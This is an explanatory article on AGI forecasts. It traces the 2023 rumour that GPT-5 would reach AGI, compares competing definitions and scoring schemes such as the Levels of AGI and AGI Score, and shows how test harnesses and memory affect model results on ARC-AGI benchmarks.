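# Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence and the Claim That the Next GPT Will Learn Like a Human

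## Where does the claim about the next GPT come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, although companies and researchers define it differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long named AGI as its goal. The claim that its next GPT model would achieve AGI goes back to a Twitter post by the entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) on 27 March 2023, thirteen days after the release of GPT-4. Chen wrote that he had been told "gpt5 is scheduled to complete training this december" and that OpenAI expected the model to achieve AGI. Within days, news sites were saying that GPT-5 might think and learn like a human.

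### Chen's post

Chen did not speak for OpenAI and named no source. He was the co-founder of Runway Financial, a financial software company, and a former vice president at the delivery service Postmates, according to Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could rival human intelligence with next-level upgrade* mistakenly placed him at Runway, a different company that makes AI video tools, which made the tip seem to come from someone in the AI industry.

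He narrowed the claim in the same thread, adding that AGI from GPT-5 was not a consensus belief inside OpenAI, but "non zero people there believe it will get there." This is a far weaker claim because it requires only one employee to hold that belief, and a company that exists to build AGI almost certainly has one who does.

The original post ended with the half-joke that everyone would argue hotly about whether GPT-5 had achieved AGI, and therefore it would have. Tom's Guide repeated this as though it were a definition. Some people replying to Chen saw more clearly that the term was disputed. One guessed that 20% of the world would already call GPT-4 AGI and that about half would call GPT-5 AGI. Another asked for a conversation about what AGI means, since everyone had their own definition, and was told, "That won't change imo."

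Chen also sketched how a model that only responds to prompts might get to AGI. He suggested giving GPT-5 a goal, running it in a loop and connecting it to ChatGPT's plugins (add-ons that let the chatbot search the web and use other software). He pointed to an experiment by Yohei Nakajima of the venture capital firm Untapped, who gave a program the objective of starting and growing a business and told it that its first task was to create its next task. According to Tom's Guide, the program searched for how to start a business, judged the results too broad, narrowed the search to small businesses and then set itself further tasks, such as writing a business plan. The headlines left out that Chen was picturing GPT-5 inside a larger piece of software, which changes the claim because he was not relying on a bigger model alone.

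### How "AGI" became "learns like a human"

Chen's post does not mention learning. That part of the claim came from journalists, who had to explain the unfamiliar abbreviation "AGI." On 31 March, Inquirer Technology's *GPT-5 Might Think Like A Human And Launch This Year* (2023) said that AGI "can think and learn like humans." Three days later, in *When will GPT 5 be released*, Eliaçık (2023) used the wording that caught on, describing AGI as software able to "learn and reason across domains and contexts, just like a human." Digital Trends' *GPT-5 could soon change the world in one incredible way* defined AGI more broadly, as the ability to comprehend and learn any task or idea that humans can.

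The articles also changed other details. Chen had said that training would end in December. A release comes months later, because developers test and adjust a model first. International Business Times' *GPT-5 Could Release By End Of The Year* instead gave December as the month in which GPT-5 would achieve AGI. Windows Central's *Get ready for the next big thing in chatting* relied on a report by BGR, which relied on Chen's tweets. The articles all trace back to one thread, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. However, Eliaçık reported Chen's clarification and conceded that AGI has no clear definition or measure, and MSPoweruser noted that many would find the claim questionable while GPT-4 was still far from flawless.

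### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately answer Fox's questions about the tweets. Its first public statement on the subject came on 13 April 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman spoke by video to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was replying to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

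Altman was more specific on 16 May, when he testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records him saying that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Asked about AGI, he said it "may take a long time, I'm not sure," according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In June he told an audience in India that OpenAI was still looking for the new ideas GPT-5 would need and was "nowhere close to it," as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

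Altman had a reason to play down the next model while people were asking his company to stop building it, and not everyone shared his account. The Decoder noted that Morgan Stanley analysts had inferred in February, from sales of graphics chips, that GPT-5's training was already under way. Altman's statements contradicted Chen's timetable, but he did not deny that some of his staff expected AGI from GPT-5.

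### What a GPT model is

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer. A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. GPT models are large language models, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

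Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets most of those weights. The model predicts each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Grammar, facts, arithmetic and a sense of how arguments run all help with prediction, so the model acquires some of each. More text, more parameters and more computing power generally lower the penalty further.

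After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes outputs similar to those that scored well more probable. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This stage can teach a model to follow instructions, work through long problems and operate software. It is most effective where success is easy to check.

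Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it use more computing power on each question. The model may write out many steps of reasoning before it answers, or produce several answers and keep the best. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's staff suggested doing the latter by hand, by making the same coding request in several browser tabs and picking the best result. These methods make better use of what the model already has without changing its weights, but each answer costs more.

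The balance between these methods has shifted since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts guided, reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It says that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Developers still use pretraining, however. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 graphics processors.

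### What counts as a generation

A generation here means a release with a new main number, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, not an update such as GPT-5.6. At first, the number tracked model size fairly well. GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 (2019) had about ten times as many, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing the size of the model and the amounts of data and computing power used to train it, so outsiders can no longer tell how much larger one generation is than the last.

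The number now also covers more than one model. In February 2025 Altman announced that GPT-5 would unify OpenAI's separate models (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*). The released product routes each request to whichever version suits it, and Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*, considered "AI model" a bit of a misnomer for it. OpenAI decides when a system gets a new main number, so a "next GPT" is partly a matter of branding, and the step from one number to the next has no fixed size.

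### Benchmarks and harnesses

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. A high score is also weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because the tasks may resemble the training data or differ from real work. Benchmark results alone therefore do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap".

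Every test of a model runs it within other software, called the harness, which controls what the model sees, what information it keeps from earlier steps, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. Chen's goal, loop and plugins made up a harness.

The harness can have a large effect on a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a system must work out for itself, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in a harness with two changed settings. In the Hacker News thread that kibae opened on *GPT-6 Astra*, a reader quoted a line from the benchmark's scorecard saying that Sol would have scored roughly 30% with that harness. If that estimate is right, the harness accounts for about 22 of the 92 points between the two models. The remaining gap is still very wide, but comparing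 the two listed scores directly overstates the difference between the models.

### Four claims in one

The popular version of the rumour, that the next GPT will be AGI and learn like a human, combines claims about a date, a threshold, an ability and a cause. Some of these could be true and others false, and they do not all come from the same people.

The date is the simplest part of the claim to check, and it was wrong. Altman testified that OpenAI had no plans to start training before the middle of November 2023, which left about six weeks for a run that Chen's post said would end in December. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (*GPT-5 and the new era of work*, 2025), twenty months after that December. In the meantime, it released models under other names, including o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

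The threshold is AGI, and the answer depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's (2026) *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This standard concerns output, so a system could meet it without learning anything after its release.

The press added the claim about human-like learning across domains. This ability is separate from the threshold, which is about outperforming people at economically valuable work. Children learn new skills quickly from very little experience, but they don't outperform anyone at such work. A model with vast training might outperform people at it and still need far more experience than a child to learn something new.

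The claim comes from the assumption that one new generation of GPT is enough to reach humanlike learning. In 2023, this assumption usually went unstated or took the form of guesses about model size. Eliaçık repeated speculation that GPT-5 might have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. That same April, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways," according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023).

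Missing the date did little to weaken the rest of the claim, because "the next GPT" always refers to a model that has yet to appear. Before GPT-5 came out, some people already thought OpenAI's o3 had reached AGI, but Altman disagreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is probably coming sometime this summer*. At GPT-5's launch, he called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but still not AGI, partly because it did not keep learning once in use, as CP24's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025) and Windows Central reported. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in a briefing that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

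Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. The threshold depends on what "general" means and whether Astra meets any of the existing definitions. The ability depends on whether current models learn new things the way people do. Judging the cause requires measuring how much each GPT generation improved on the last and whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps, since a single release is more likely to reach a distant threshold if capability jumps. The date is settled for GPT-5 but still open for AGI, where the evidence is the record of the people who forecast it: company leaders and researchers, survey respondents, forecasting panels, and those who calculate dates from trends.

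## What does "general" mean in artificial general intelligence?

The word "general" in AGI originally distinguished it from programs that do a single job, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the full phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology to mean systems that would rival the human brain and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that calls for human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the same phrase in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He coined it for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described AGI systems as able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built.

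Gubrud focused on the work a machine could take over, while Goertzel's book focused more on what it could learn. Current definitions still differ on this point. Most judge a system by the economic value of its work, the range of tasks it does well, its strengths and weaknesses across human mental abilities, or how efficiently it learns new skills.

### Economic output

OpenAI's charter sets an economic test for AGI, outperforming people at "most economically valuable work," but does not define "most." The word could mean just over half or nearly all, and the charter does not specify whether to count tasks, jobs or wages. It also does not mention robots, although much valuable work is physical. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind inferred in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work,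 because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

Morris and colleagues liked that economic value can be measured, but thought it might miss part of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, for example, may have no clear price. A system also has to be in use before it can produce economic value. A capable system that the law kept out of medicine would fail a test based on earnings.

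OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder economic test, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues objected in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

OpenAI's wording has varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," a definition that does not mention work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept AGI in the company's mission but did not define it.

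### Breadth and performance

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid, usually known as "Levels of AGI." One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
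| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

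The cognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional. Autonomy has a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. A system could therefore be AGI on this grid even if people only used it as a tool, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be autonomous.

The grid also shows how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues matched OpenAI's charter to level 4, Exceptional AGI, and Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, to level 2. Level 1 corresponds to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 argument that chatbots such as GPT-4 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages.

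Nobody can yet use the grid to settle a dispute about a particular system, because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or decide what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed grading generality itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the grid allows only "narrow" or "general." Google DeepMind also has a conflict of interest, because it builds AI systems and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the choice of benchmarks and any later revision of the levels remain tied to it.

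In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to carry out the missing tests. They divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give private tests of each faculty to both an AI system and a large sample of people, then plot where the system falls in the human range. The result is a profile across the ten faculties, with no overall score. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks.

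Their human sample is also different, a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education rather than people skilled at each task. This matters most for specialised abilities, because a model could write better code than most adults and still be worse than most programmers.

Burnell and colleagues gave profiles only for imaginary systems because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that Google DeepMind had launched a public contest to build such tests.

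### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues had already quantified a similar idea in October 2025. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Versatility is the range of a person's abilities, and proficiency is the level of each.

To decide which abilities to count, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many mental tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. It groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list or spotting a rule, into broad ones such as memory and reasoning. At the top of the hierarchy is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others.

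Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and weighted them equally at 10% each to reward breadth. They divided each domain's points among narrower abilities and described tasks to test them, many based on tests for people. Evaluators can give a model the tasks, judge its answers and add up the points. The total is the "AGI Score," and 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
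|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

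Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. The tasks test whether a system remembers information from recent experience. A user might ask it to summarise the ending of a novel draft they shared yesterday, or to format a balance sheet according to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Both models could use information in the current conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues found no appreciable ability to store it for later.

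No one appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model, so the latest figure is still GPT-5's 57%. When Hendrycks and colleagues published that figure, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

A test designed for people may also mean something different for a machine. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what they talked about yesterday, so a psychologist can infer a lot about a person from a few tests. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none in memory storage. Morris and colleagues had warned that researchers should check whether human intelligence tests are suitable for computers before using the tests on them.

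AI models show something like *g* on some tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single statistical factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. But all five are text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or coding, so they don't show whether memory and hearing improve along with those abilities.

### Why an average can mislead

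Adding up the scores for the ten domains lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that a system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommended publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argued for changing the calculation instead. He showed the difference using the general knowledge domain, which has five equally weighted parts: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned all the available points in the first four parts, but in culture GPT-4 earned none and GPT-5 earned half.

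The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 80 for GPT-4 and 90 for GPT-5. For the geometric mean, the five scores are multiplied together and the fifth root is taken. With the scores written as fractions, GPT-5's result is:

(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/5) = 0.871, or 87.1%

GPT-4's zero would make the whole product zero, however good its other scores were. To avoid that, Fourati replaced any zero with a tiny floor value of 0.000001:

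(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.000001)^(1/5) = 0.063, or 6.3%

The gap between the two models grows from 10 points to about 81, although only the culture score has changed.

GPT-4's 6.3% depends heavily on the floor. A floor of 0.001 would give 25.1%, and a floor of one billionth would give 1.6%, but neither change would reflect new information about what GPT-4 knows. The zero is also imprecise, because Hendrycks and colleagues awarded whole points, with only two available for culture. GPT-4 could have scored zero while knowing something about the subject. The geometric mean is most sensitive near zero, where such coarse scores are least reliable.

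Fourati did not rely on the geometric mean alone. He used a family of averages in which a number *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score in the set. Fourati calculated the average for every value of *p* from −1 to 1, then took the mean height of the resulting curve. GPT-4 scored 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 24%. (His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

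He also modelled a hypothetical successor, "GPT-6?", by raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% and leaving its other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rises by only three points, while the geometric mean rises from about 16% to about 55%. Some of that jump is again due to the floor, but the example shows how much a forecast can depend on the formula. Progress towards AGI that looks steady under an ordinary average can seem, under a stricter one, to stall for years and then jump when a developer fixes one weakness.

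The score also depends on which tests are used. Fourati applied the same formula to 17 popular benchmarks and got 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. None of those benchmarks measures memory that lasts from one day to the next, so his score doesn't reflect the weakness that lowered GPT-5's. Fourati cautioned that no percentage can measure progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

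*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system's worst result in every family of abilities has to pass a threshold. This avoids averaging across families, but someone still has to choose the families and thresholds. For GPT-5, the table of ten scores is more useful than any of these totals, because it shows that the main gap was memory storage.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

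The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can."

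Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to the popular claim that AGI learns like a human. But it is about the results of learning, so a machine could qualify even if it learned in a completely different way from the brain.

Efficiency could mean using few examples, few actions, little money or little energy. ARC-AGI-3 measures actions. It places a system in a new game-like environment and compares the number of actions the system takes with the number taken by the median person who finished the level. A model may need few actions because it trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether that counts as learning "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether the earlier training is included.

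The definition is also much broader than the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize did not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals while the real world is open-ended.

### Scientific invention

Some leaders of AI companies base their standard on what exceptional people can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. This demanding standard is mainly about intellectual work, so a system could meet it without having every human ability.

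In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI would have "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all," including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). His standard requires an AI to come up with important new conjectures as well as solve problems that people have set. He called coming up with such conjectures much harder.

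Hassabis's standard is far above Competent AGI, the level that his own company's researchers thought fitted most earlier definitions. Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult, and very few skilled adults ever propose a major scientific theory. Most people would not count as generally intelligent by Hassabis's standard, since he is comparing one machine with the best of humanity as a whole.

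### How one system gets different verdicts

Whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered models like it to be AGI already. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT on the lowest of their five AGI levels, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27%. They mostly agreed about what such models could do, but not about whether a wide range of abilities is enough for AGI when many of them are unreliable.

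A newer example is GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 led GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Leading GDPval-AA does not show that a model meets OpenAI's definition, because the ranking compares models with one another. Still, someone judging GPT-5.5 by its usefulness at work would have thought it much closer to AGI than someone judging it by its score on unfamiliar games.

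Researchers also disagree about whether workarounds count. A model without lasting memory can keep notes in a file, or reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "contortions" that create a "brittle illusion of general capability." They consider them too expensive and inefficient for tasks that build up weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They accept that, oddly, this makes a person seem more intelligent with a calculator, and that a system with web search could pass a memory test by looking up the answers.

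An employer may not care whether an AI accountant remembers a client or rereads its notes about them, as long as the accounts are right. OpenAI's definition supports this view. But the difference matters for the claim that a model learns like a human, because a system that rereads its notes may not have become any better at the job.

Some researchers would therefore rather drop AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions and argues against organising the field around the term.

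### Are disputes about dates really about definitions?

Different definitions of AGI are a good explanation for arguments about existing systems. Everyone can try the same chatbot, so if one person calls it AGI and another does not, they are probably using different standards. Definitions also affect forecasts, though they don't fully explain disagreements about when AGI will arrive. Someone waiting for Competent AGI should expect an earlier date than someone waiting for Exceptional AGI, even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

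Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between Hassabis and Amodei when they appeared together at Davos in January 2026. Kahn reports that Amodei expected "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years, while Hassabis, whose standard is broader, thought human-level AGI was five to ten years away. Yet both were talking about outstanding science, and Hassabis thought that AI might still need one or two breakthroughs, including ways to learn continuously and from only a few examples. Even with a shared definition, they could still disagree about whether those breakthroughs are necessary and how long they would take.

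Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagreed with both companies about the method. He said that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He and Amodei would still disagree under any reasonable definition. Even when researchers in surveys all receive the same written definition of human-level AI, their forecasts of when it will arrive range over decades.

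## Do current models learn new things the way people do?

Learning like a human involves at least three abilities that researchers can measure separately. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Transfer is how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, and retention is whether the learner still has it the next day or the next month. Someone learning to drive needs a few dozen hours of practice, can then drive an unfamiliar car, and still knows how to drive after a weekend off.

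The best models of late 2026 are better at some of these abilities than others. They can work out some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. Their skills carry over to other problems less predictably than people's do, and what they learn while in use normally lasts only as text stored outside the network.

### Weights and context

A language model can learn something new in two ways. Training changes the model's weights, but it takes a great many examples, and developers normally stop changing the weights once they release the model. In-context learning uses material in the model's current input and doesn't change the weights. For example, a user can paste in the rules of a newly invented card game and play a hand against the model, but would have to paste the rules in again to play in a new conversation.

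The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits this kind of learning. Long tasks overflow it, so developers use several substitutes for lasting memory. The model can write notes, which the surrounding software adds to later inputs. Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. A searchable history stores the old text so the model can look things up.

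All of these methods lose information. Notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time, and a search helps only if the model runs it. OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-6 Astra that compaction "can leave out details about why a fix failed." So in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes missed.

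Some researchers do change the weights during a test. In test-time training, a program trains the network further on the few examples that come with a puzzle before the network produces an answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It gets 20% of one set of puzzles right. A machine can therefore sometimes learn from a few examples without a GPT model's vast pretraining, but 20% is a low score, and the network learns nothing it can use on the next puzzle.

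### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Those puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019 to test his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did little better until developers trained them to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

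ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

In both versions, the test taker has all the evidence from the start and never has to decide what to try next. A child with a new toy or an employee with unfamiliar software learns mostly by trying things.

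### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and presses one of five keys, undoes a move or clicks a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

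ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out the scoring. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is:

(*h* / *a*)²

A system earns 25% on a level if it takes twice as many actions as the person, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, so a system that matches the person's action count on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 40%. A system can score up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the person, but no more than 100% on a game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can think as long as it likes between them.

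ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill, to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that someone finished each one. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

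The human baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would score 48%. A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking," meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that would produce that gap. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, still far below 48%.

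In its account of the human tests, ARC Prize wrote that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human," which is almost the same wording as the popular claim about GPT. It added that AGI had not arrived and cited the human data as proof.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

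| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

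The weights were the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap between the best scores comes from the information available to the model at each turn. OpenAI had already found in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol, that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

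These results suggest that much of what looked like poor reasoning was forgetting, but it is less clear which kind of forgetting mattered most. Astra still gained about 61 points from the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none." If that setting produces no hidden reasoning, there was none to preserve, and the gain must come from how the harness handles the rest of the record. Running Astra with only one of the two features switched on would help settle the question.

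The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers their plan from one move to the next without writing it down. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every developer the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to record.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argued that Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%, because both came from the standard harness. That comparison is sound, but the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3%. Astra was much better than Sol both with those features and without them.

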